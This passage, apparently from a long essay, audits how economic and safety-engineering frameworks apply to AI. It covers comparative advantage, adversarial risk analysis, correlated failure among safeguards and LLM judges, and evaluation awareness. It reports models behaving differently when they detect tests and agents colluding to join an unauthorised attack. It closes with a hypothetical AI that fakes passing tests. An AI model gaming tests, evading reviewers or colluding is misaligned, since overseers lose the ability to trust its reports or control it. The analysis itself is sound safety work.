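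An auditor can accept much of this, because the example of the ball and the feather shows why falsehood alone is a poor reason to reject a premise. But Friedman also held that a theory is incomplete until it specifies the circumstances in which it works, and that this specification is particularly likely to change with experience. For a borrowed framework, people worked out those circumstances in the source field. Banks know something about how often two employees approve the same fraudulent payment, but their records don't show how often two copies of a model would do so.

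The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* A good used car is one that drives well, so by Friedman's reasoning a buyer should test-drive it and ignore anything a mechanic finds in the engine. That would make sense if a test drive showed everything about how the car will perform, but it shows only a small sample, so the mechanic's opinion is useful too, particularly when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it in new conditions. Applying a framework to AI always means using it in new conditions. Hausman grants that some defects don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that inspection matters less after a long record of good performance. Friedman himself allowed that a theory's success with one class of phenomena gives some confidence about another, depending on how closely related we judge the two to be. The purpose of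 the audit is to judge how closely related AI is to the cases where the borrowed framework has worked.

A theory can also make true predictions for bad reasons. Caamaño Alegre gives an example from the economist Tony Lawson, in which a theory says that all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white, so all polar bears are white. The prediction is correct for every polar bear anyone checks, but the theory fails when someone applies it to a brown dog that eats snow. According to *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), the economist Paul Samuelson raised the underlying logical point against Friedman. He argued that accurate predictions in a limited area don't validate a theory's assumptions as a whole, and that predictions derived from a false assumption need not be true.

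### Three ways to assume something false

In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) replied to Friedman that economists use unrealistic assumptions in at least three ways, which Friedman had treated as if they were alike. A *negligibility assumption* is a claim that some factor has too little effect to matter. A *domain assumption* is a claim about where the theory applies. A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification that economists use to develop the theory and intend to correct later.

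One sentence can express any of the three. "Assume that the government's budget is balanced" could mean that the balance makes no detectable difference to the result, that the result holds only for governments with balanced budgets, or that the economist will start with the simple case and deal with deficits afterwards. "Assume that the reviewers' errors are independent" is ambiguous in the same way, and each reading gives the auditor a different job:

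| Kind | What the assumption means | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Any correlation is too small to matter | How large the correlation is for the AI reviewers |
| Domain | The rule is only for reviewers who err independently | Whether the AI reviewers qualify |
| Heuristic | Start with independence and add the correlation later | Whether anyone has added it, and what happened to the result |

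Musgrave suspected that when a theory is criticized, its defenders change an assumption from one kind to another without anyone noticing. Suppose a manager says that any correlation between two AI reviewers is negligible. When shown measured correlations of 0.36 or more on a related task, the manager replies that the two-signature rule was only ever for independent reviewers. That is a fair reply, but the rule then gives no assurance about the company's actual reviewers, and the manager can no longer quote a joint miss rate of one in a hundred.

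Changing an assumption from one kind to another can also be good science. Isaac Newton at first neglected the pull of the planets on one another because it was so small. When astronomers' observations became more precise, he treated the assumption as a first approximation and, unlike the manager, went on to do the extra work of developing a theory of how the planets disturb each other's orbits.

Some false assumptions are meant to stay in a model. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, whose work Caamaño Alegre also reviews, points to von Thünen's model of farming around a single isolated city, with uniform soil and climate and no outside trade. No such place exists, but the assumptions isolate the effect of transport costs on land use. The conclusion that distance affects what farmers grow can hold even when nearly all of the assumptions are false, but a forecast of which crop will grow in a particular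 valley cannot. People often misuse models like this by treating a general tendency as a forecast for a specific case.

### Comparative advantage and human wages

The theory of comparative advantage isolates a tendency in this way. It comes from the study of international trade, where David Ricardo used it in the early nineteenth century to explain why a country could gain from trading with another that was better at making everything. Some writers now use it to argue that people will always have well-paid work, however capable AI becomes.

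Suppose that in an hour a human can make either 1 unit of good A or 1 unit of good B, and an AI can make either 100 A or 10 B. The AI is better at both, but to make one B, the human gives up one A, while the AI gives up ten. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in B. If the human moves an hour from A to B, and the AI moves a tenth of an hour from B to A, the amount of B stays the same and there are nine more units of A. The theorem guarantees this gain in output but doesn't cover wages.

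First, suppose anyone can buy as many AI hours as they like for $1 each. The AI makes a unit of B for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a human more than that for one. The human then earns at most 10 cents an hour making B, or 1 cent an hour making A.

Now suppose AI hours are scarce, and A sells for $1. An AI hour spent on A brings in $100. If the AI's owner used that hour to make 10 units of B instead, each would cost $10 in lost sales. So the human can charge up to $10 for a unit of B and earn up to $10 an hour.

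In both cases, the theorem holds and the human does best by making B. But the highest possible wage differs by a factor of 100, because AI hours are unlimited in one case and scarce in the other. Trade economists didn't need to stress the premise that labor is scarce, because a country has only so many workers.

The desired conclusion also needs to be stated more carefully than it usually is. When AI hours are unlimited, A costs only 1 cent, so a wage of 10 cents buys ten units of A, just as a wage of $10 does when A costs $1. Someone who needed only A and B would be equally well off in both cases. But people need food, housing and heat, and they can't live on 10 cents an hour unless AI makes these much cheaper. The conclusion to be established should therefore be that people will be able to earn enough to live on, however capable AI becomes.

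| Premise | Suppose it is false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goods come in any quantity, however small | People must buy whole units | Stands |
| Humans and AI differ in what they are relatively good at | AI makes 100 of either good in an hour | Weakens: with scarce AI hours, the human earns $1 an hour instead of up to $10 |
| AI hours are scarce | Anyone can buy unlimited AI hours for $1 each | Reverses: the human earns at most 10 cents an hour |
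| AI does not drive up the price of what people need | AI and people compete for energy and land | Undetermined until we know how far prices rise |

The premise that gives comparative advantage its name turns out to matter less than scarcity does.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is the most prominent defender of the optimistic view, which he sets out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, some amount of computing power ("compute") produces $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour, but it still makes sense to leave the doctoring to the human because the compute produces more value in engineering. When Smith republished the post two years later, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed, and that the argument requires a limit on AI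 that doesn't apply to people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also argues that compute will stay scarce relative to human labour, because demand for it rises faster as its cost falls.

Critics mostly accept the theorem but deny that any conclusion about pay follows from it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects more generally that the model's simplifying assumptions fail in situations too different from the one it was made for.

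The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) treats this most explicitly in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In his model, a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the compute it would take to replace them. Both wages in the example above follow this rule. An AI needs a tenth of an hour to make what a human makes in an hour, so a human can earn at most a tenth of what an AI hour is worth, whether that is $1 or $100.

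Restrepo also explains why Ricardo's principle doesn't keep AI out of human work. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods itself and sets their relative price. In his model, wages stay above zero and are higher on average than before advanced AI, but they stop rising with the economy. If H is the compute needed to replicate all human work and Q is the total supply of compute, labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H). This limit is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H.

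Smith and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about what happens to the value of a unit of compute. Smith expects it to keep rising, because a richer society wants more from AI and bids up the price of AI's best uses. In Restrepo's model it settles at a constant, because compute can eventually do every task that would otherwise hold up growth. Smith's argument seems incomplete. Greater wealth raises demand for AI, but more compute raises supply, and he doesn't explain why demand should stay ahead forever. Restrepo's result describes a distant limit, and many people could live out their working lives before the economy reaches it.

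Smith, too, worries about the last row of the table. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but urban land and the time people spent caring for horses became more valuable in other uses. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy in the same way, people might be unable to afford food, so he favours some limit on the land and energy that data centres can take. The two sides are now arguing about the prices of compute and energy, which economists can measure.

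### Objections to the whole approach

In a dispute about whether the economics of delegation applies to AI, the economist Robin Hanson complained that thousands of critiques say we can't trust some economic theory because its assumptions are unproven and often wrong, and its conclusions are sensitive to them. Anyone can say this about any theory in any field, so it gives no particular reason to reject one of them.

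Hanson is right about critiques that only list false assumptions. To answer him, the auditor has to show that a particular conclusion fails when a particular premise does, and accept that other conclusions still hold. The gain of nine units of A, for instance, still holds when AI hours become unlimited. A common reply to Hanson is that some fields deserve more trust than others, since physicists can land a probe on a distant planet and economists can't forecast a recession. But that only ranks frameworks by how well they work in their own fields.

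The critics also call "AI is different" special pleading, an exception to a rule claimed without justification. They say that proponents can dismiss any obstacle by imagining an intelligent enough system, and can describe that system so vaguely that it differs from the precedent in whatever way suits their argument. Evidence from today's systems can't count against the claim because it is always about later ones. The critics add that historians still disagree about the causes of events with full archives, so predictions from first principles about an unprecedented system deserve even less confidence.

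The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades as people and organisations adapted to them, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate species that people cannot control. On this view, anyone thinking about AI should start with the frameworks that worked for earlier technologies and set one aside only for a good reason.

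The history of technology is a sensible place to start, but it is also a source field, and an auditor can test what people borrow from it. Electricity, for example, can start a fire, but it doesn't seek out the weakest fuses. If a conclusion about controlling AI depends on AI being passive in this way, the auditor should test that premise like any other. A conclusion that hospitals and banks will take years to reorganise around AI may not need the premise.

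To answer the charge of special pleading, an auditor needs to name an assumption, a conclusion that depends on it, and the mechanism that connects them. "Comparative advantage won't apply to superintelligence" includes none of these. A better objection is that the conclusion about living wages depends on AI hours being scarce. If firms can always add more AI hours at a constant low cost, competition will push the price of whatever AI makes down towards that cost, and no buyer will pay a person more for the same thing. A defender of the framework can then reply that chips or power stations will get more expensive as firms build more of them, and both sides know what evidence would help to decide.

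An auditor who claims that an AI system will defeat a premise needs to explain why, for example by identifying a feature the system has or will probably have, showing how that feature defeats the premise, and, where possible, citing a case in which it has already done so. "A smarter system would find a way" is not enough, but the auditor can't be required to name the exact action. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to an engine without knowing which move will win, because the engine searches far more positions and has a record of beating stronger players.

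Hanson put the burden of argument on those who say that AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. This is reasonable for a conclusion that has held up in many different settings, but less so when the conclusion depends on a premise that was true in every setting anyone studied, such as the scarcity of labour in the theory of trade. The record then doesn't show what happens without the premise, so people who want to keep the conclusion should have to show that the premise also holds for AI.

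## When the controlled system works against its controls

Safety engineers have mostly worked with things like pipes, which don't choose to corrode where inspectors won't look. They could therefore assume that hazards occur at stable rates, that safeguards fail independently, and that a system behaves in use as it did under test. An adversarial system chooses its actions partly for their effect on the controls, so it can make all three assumptions false, though safeguards often fail together even without an adversary.

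### Hazards with stable rates

Probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear plants, is the main engineering method that relies on stable rates. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, draw a tree of what might follow each one, and give every branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that accident. If a cooling pump fails once in ten years, and its backup fails to start one time in a hundred, the plant loses both about once in a thousand years. The numbers come from records of similar pumps, and they stay useful because installing a better backup doesn't make the main pump fail more often.

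In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security applied this method to terrorists. Its Biological Threat Risk Assessment was a computer model that compared the risks from the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The tree began with how often a group would start an attack, then covered the group's choices, such as which agent to use. Experts assigned probabilities to these choices, much as they might have estimated the chance of a pump failing.

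A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It advised the department not to base decisions on the model until its faults were corrected. Some of the faults were mathematical mistakes, but the committee also called it a fundamental problem that the model treated terrorists' decisions only as random variables, as one might treat a natural disaster. The model's probabilities described the past, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust to any weakness they can see. The committee wrote that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

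Suppose a building has two entrances. Attacks succeed 40% of the time at the front entrance and 10% of the time at the side entrance. The table compares attackers who pick an entrance at random with attackers who pick the weaker one.

| | Front | Side | Success if attackers pick at random | Success if attackers pick the weaker entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
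| After the owner hardens the front | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| After the owner hardens the front again | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 10% |

The first round of hardening is worthwhile whether attackers pick at random or deliberately. The second removes more than a quarter of the remaining risk if they pick at random, but none if they pick deliberately.

Better records would not fix this. Suppose nine in ten attackers used the front entrance because it was the weak one. An analyst who puts those odds into the tree gets an overall success rate of 37%, which matches the record. After the first round of hardening, the same calculation gives 5.5%, but those odds no longer hold, because attackers who notice the new locks will go to the side entrance and succeed 10% of the time.

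Code review also catches some kinds of flaws less reliably than others. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and a reviewer misses 5% of the flaws of nine kinds and 55% of the tenth. The reviewer's average miss rate is 10%, but an author who writes only flaws of the tenth kind gets more than half of them through. Training that rewards passing review can produce such an author, just as training produced the model that games its tests.

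Officials also used a shorter formula, threat times vulnerability times consequence, to calculate risk and decide which infrastructure to protect. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that it leaves out correlations among the three factors. At the building, for example, threat depends on vulnerability, because attackers go where the locks are weak. Cox recommended that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis.

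Suppose the building's owner can afford to remove 40 percentage points of vulnerability in total. If attackers pick an entrance at random, their average chance of getting in falls to 5% however the owner divides the money. But if they pick the weaker entrance, spending everything on the front leaves them a 10% chance at the side, while removing 35 points from the front and 5 from the side leaves them a 5% chance at either.

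Supporters of the older method argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the event is a storm or a terrorist's choice. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike storms, can read a risk assessment and act on it. They imagined an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood and always picks the one in the middle. The attack that the experts rank as most likely then never happens, however good the experts are.

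Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Since plan B looks better for the attacker, the obvious defence is to guard heavily against B.

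But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, and will switch to plan A if it wouldn't. Guarding heavily against B saves 540,000 lives on average, which is 60% of 900,000. Guarding lightly against both saves 576,000, which is 60% of 800,000 plus another 12% of 800,000, because the attacker turns to plan A 40% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those cases. If the attacker can't do this research, guarding heavily against B is better. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the event tree does not represent. A model that can run a copy of its own reviewer can likewise test a plan in advance.

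### Replacing rates with choices

*Adversarial risk analysis* keeps the arithmetic of probabilistic risk analysis but derives the attacker's probabilities from a model of how the attacker decides. The expected loss from a defence d is

Σ π(a | d) × s(a, d) × L(a, d)

where the sum runs over the possible attacks a, π(a | d) is the chance that the attacker chooses a when the defence is d, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. An analyst who uses fixed rates has the same π for every defence. In adversarial risk analysis, π changes with the defence, and the defender picks the d with the smallest total.

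In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain how to estimate π. The analyst assumes that the attacker seeks the best result by his own standards, and writes down a range of possibilities for what the attacker wants and believes. A computer then repeatedly draws one combination from this range and works out the best attack for it. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it comes out best.

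The building's owner might be 70% confident that the attacker knows which entrance is weaker, and otherwise expect the attacker to pick at random. The chance of a successful attack is then 35.5% at the start and 9.25% after the first round of hardening. These figures lie between those in the table's last two columns, and they change if the owner learns more about the attacker.

Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about how things turn out once both sides have acted, such as whether a lock holds. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. *Concept* uncertainty is about how the attacker decides, which might be by careful calculation, habit or a coin toss. Ordinary risk analysis deals with aleatory uncertainty, but assessing the other two requires knowledge of the attacker that a defender may not have.

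The attacker may also anticipate the defender. An attacker who expects guards at the front will go to the side, and a defender who expects this will move the guards. Each further step of such reasoning gives the analyst more to estimate. With human attackers, the analyst can usually stop early, because experiments suggest that people rarely reason more than two steps deep outside structured games such as chess. When the controlled system is an AI, stopping early assumes that it reasons no more deeply than the people in those experiments.

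Analysts find it hard to forecast an adversary's actions even when the adversary is human. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) tested a method that breaks each forecast into smaller judgements and then recombines them. Participants who revised and corrected their judgements forecast somewhat better, but the task was mentally demanding.

AI developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and count what it does, which counter-terrorism analysts can't do with a terrorist. But developers know less than analysts do about what their subject wants, or whether "wants" is the right word for a model. The counts could make up for much of what developers don't know, provided the model behaves in those trials as it would in use.

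Brown and Cox suggest that a defender who can't narrow down the attacker's probabilities should list all the probabilities that fit the evidence and choose the defence whose worst case is least bad. For the building, this means planning for an attacker who always finds the weaker entrance. The defender can know less about what the attacker wants, but still needs a list of the entrances.

The committee that reviewed the bioterrorism model recommended that the department keep its event trees and add models of intelligent adversaries to them. A tree can still describe what happens after an attacker releases an agent, because the spread of a disease does not depend on the defender's plans the way a terrorist's choice does. An AI developer could similarly keep fixed rates for disk failures and power cuts.

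### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers put several safeguards in a row so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss one case in ten and fail independently, all three miss the same case with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three at once. This common cause occurs in 2% of cases. The remaining failures are independent, with a rate of 8% for each safeguard, so all three fail separately in 0.08³ of cases, or about 0.05%. In total, all three fail in about 2.05% of cases, or one in 49. That is about 20 times as often as the first calculation suggested, although each safeguard's overall failure rate is unchanged.

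A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only improve this to about one in 50, because it doesn't address the common cause. Halving the shared part of the failures, from a fifth to a tenth, would improve it to one in 93. An engineer who assumes the safeguards fail independently will keep adding more when it would be better to find out what they have in common.

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Software engineers once hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against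 a missile. They gave the students the same specification, told them not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases.

The researchers then ran all 27 of the students' programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested extensively. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the 1,255 cases.

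Programs from the two universities shared faults, so a common teacher was not the explanation. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who had never met made the same mistakes on them.

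Differences in difficulty alone can make two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, even if they work separately. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular kind of flaw. Two equally good reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all flaws, this equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive whenever some kinds of flaw are harder to find than others, so more flaws get past both reviewers than independence would predict.

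A reviewer that misses 5% of flaws of nine kinds and 55% of a tenth misses one flaw in ten on average if all ten kinds are equally common. If reviewers' misses were independent across this mix, two such reviewers would both miss 1% of flaws, and three would all miss one in 1,000. Because they share a weakness, two both miss 3.25% and three all miss about one in 60. If the author writes only flaws of the tenth kind, three reviewers all miss about one in six, even though they haven't colluded and each still misses only one in ten of the ordinary mix. Any claim that reviewers err independently applies to a particular mix of cases, and an adversarial author can choose a different one.

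Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and claimed only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Hatton, another software researcher, also failed to find independence but later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one. An auditor should therefore reject the figure of one in 1,000 but not conclude that the extra safeguards are worthless.

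Independence is even harder to establish for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it at such low failure rates. A failure that happens once in a billion hours happens about once in 114,000 years, so nobody can test a system long enough to observe such failures, let alone see whether they coincide.

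Language models show the same pattern as the students, on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This affects oversight directly, because a model that grades others by its own answers will mark their mistakes as correct when it shares them. In the study, such judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

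Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. If n judges have equal accuracy and an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 in their main panel of ten judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member.

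Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another, so the correct answer often lost the vote.

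The highest correlation in these studies comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human figures come from different questions and an unexpected election result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models from three companies give three independent opinions.

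An auditor can look for models whose differences make them less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If one model's text helps a program compress another's, the two share patterns of writing. After correcting for the frequency of individual characters, they measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes on ten sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086. When pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning instead, the scores barely differed. An auditor could use the compression method to choose a second reviewer, but even the most different pairs failed together more often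 than chance.

These studies measured honest mistakes on questions with known answers. They don't show how often two models would share a willingness to hide something.

Independence also requires that the parts don't communicate. Knight and Leveson could tell their students not to talk, and they answered questions by email so that nobody would let something slip in conversation. With AI agents, this assumption failed badly in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

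If each agent had independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been practically zero. Anyone who estimated the risk from a single agent and multiplied it by 1,200 would have planned for a few isolated cases rather than for hundreds of agents joining at once. A developer also learns less from testing 1,200 agents that share information than from running 1,200 separate trials.

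### Behaviour under test

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops below 5% when p is above about 0.3%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The rule requires the runs to be independent and typical of how the model behaves in use.

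Engineers have already met a system that broke the second requirement. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road they released up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have made regulators more confident that the cars complied. In this case the people who wrote the software, rather than the system itself, planned the deception.

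An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Consider a model that misbehaves at rate q when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises a share r of tests and mistakes a share f of real situations for tests, it misbehaves in (1 − r)q of tests and (1 − f)q of real situations. With q at 5%, r at 90% and f at 20%, it misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and 4% of real situations.

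If r and f are equal, the test gives the right answer however suspicious the model is, because the harm comes from the model's ability to tell testing from use. A model that thinks everything is a test will behave in use as it did in the laboratory, for as long as it believes this.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to identify the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that, given one test and one real case at random, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and test results can mislead even when models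 recognize tests imperfectly.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting relevant information. Across more than 180 test environments that differed from its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

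Some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may have come from the models recognising tests more often. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. Suppose that, both before and after training, a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%, even though the model has become no safer.

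By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo Research examined an early version of the model and saw so much explicit awareness of this kind that it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

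Some of this may have innocent explanations. A model may behave differently because it reads an artificial scenario as fiction, much as an employee behaves differently in a fire drill. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that believes it is in an exercise might do something it would otherwise refuse to do. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because a model can mention a test without acting on it, or act on it without mentioning it. But the rule of three fails whatever the reason for the difference, because a developer who knows that a model means no harm still doesn't know what it will do outside the laboratory.

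Tests are still informative about behaviour that doesn't depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that confuses two date formats will probably do so both in tests and in use, so a developer can estimate the rate of such mistakes from test results. The developer can't use the same calculation to show that a model won't hide a flaw when it believes nobody is checking.

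### When there is no adversary

An auditor who has read about these failures may start to see adversaries everywhere, though often there are none. Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. Opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than that.

Suppose the threat to the building is floodwater, which reaches the front entrance in nine floods out of ten and the side entrance in the tenth. After the owner's first round of work, water that reaches the front gets in 5% of the time, and water that reaches the side gets in 10% of the time. The owner should probably keep working on the front, because it still accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the risk from each flood and the side for only 1. Someone planning for an intelligent attacker would instead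 strengthen the side next, because it is weaker.

Suspicion also leads people to misread causes. A suspicious investigator who saw Knight and Leveson's results might have concluded that the students had copied from one another, since programs from both universities failed on the same inputs. The investigator would then have tried to separate the students more strictly, but the students needed a better understanding of geometry and numerical precision. Similarly, when two language models choose the same wrong answer, they are most likely prone to the same mistake rather than colluding.

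This problem is worse when sabotage is rare. Suppose that one flawed code change in 1,000 is deliberate, and that investigators correctly flag 90% of deliberate flaws but also wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones as deliberate. Out of 100,000 flawed changes, they will flag 90 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. Only about one flag in 57 will be right, and engineers will be investigating motives when they could be fixing ordinary mistakes.

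Doing the calculation both ways often takes little work. After the first round of hardening, the building's risk is 7.5% if attackers pick at random and 10% if they choose. An owner who can accept 10% doesn't need to know which kind of attacker to expect. The three reviewers would miss one flaw in 60 in the first case and one in six in the second, so the company does need to know which case applies.

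An auditor can look for an adversary by changing one control and watching what happens elsewhere. If the owner strengthens the front entrance, break-ins at the side increase but floods there don't. Similarly, a company could improve its reviewer on the tenth kind of flaw, then use a separate, more careful inspection to count how many flaws of the other nine kinds the author writes. If these are ordinary mistakes, their number should stay about the same. If it rises, the author, or the training that shaped it, may be responding to the reviewer. A steady number is weaker evidence, because a system that recognises the experiment could wait until it is over.

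## When the controlled system is more capable than its controllers

A company hires specialists to do things its own staff can't, so its staff struggle to judge their work. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as principal-agent theory. A *principal* wants something done, and an *agent* does it but knows or does things that the principal can't observe. The theory is an obvious choice to borrow for AI systems that outperform the people who use them. Economists and AI researchers have publicly debated whether it applies, which gives an auditor more material than usual.

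### The basic model

Suppose a company pays a contractor to repair a fault in its software. A working repair is worth 100 to the company, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The repair works 90% of the time if the contractor makes an effort and 50% of the time otherwise, and effort costs the contractor 4 in time and trouble. The company sees whether the repair works but not how hard the contractor tried. The contractor can turn the job down at no cost, and pay can't fall below zero, a condition economists call *limited liability*.

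A flat fee gives the contractor no reason to try, so the company offers a bonus, b, for a working repair. With effort the contractor earns 0.9b − 4 on average, and without it 0.5b. Effort is worthwhile once 0.4b reaches 4, so the smallest bonus that works is 10. (At exactly 10 the contractor is indifferent, and economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.)

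The contractor's expected pay is 90% of 10, or 9, which leaves 5 after the cost of effort. If the company could watch the contractor work, it would pay 4 for effort and nothing for idleness, and the contractor would only break even. The agency rent is therefore 5. The company can't reduce this rent by offering a smaller bonus. At a bonus of 8, for example, the contractor would net 3.2 by working and 4 by idling.

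The company still does well. It keeps 81 on average (90 minus 9), compared with 50 if it offers no bonus.

An auditor would list at least these assumptions:

- The company knows everything the contractor might do, and how likely each action is to succeed.
- The company can tell a working repair from a failed one.
- The contractor wants the money.
- Somebody enforces the contract.
- The company needn't care what the contractor does with the money afterwards.

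The general theory has the same structure but allows any number of actions and outcomes. Each action has a cost and a probability of leading to each outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), who set out this theory in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, warn that the best contract depends on perfect knowledge of these costs and probabilities and can change when they change slightly.

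### An action missing from the list

Suppose an AI system takes the contractor's place and values the bonus as a contractor would. It finds a way to fake success by writing code that detects the company's tests and passes them without fixing the fault. Nobody at the company has thought of this. Faking costs the system 1. The company notices 1% of the time, and then it withholds the bonus.

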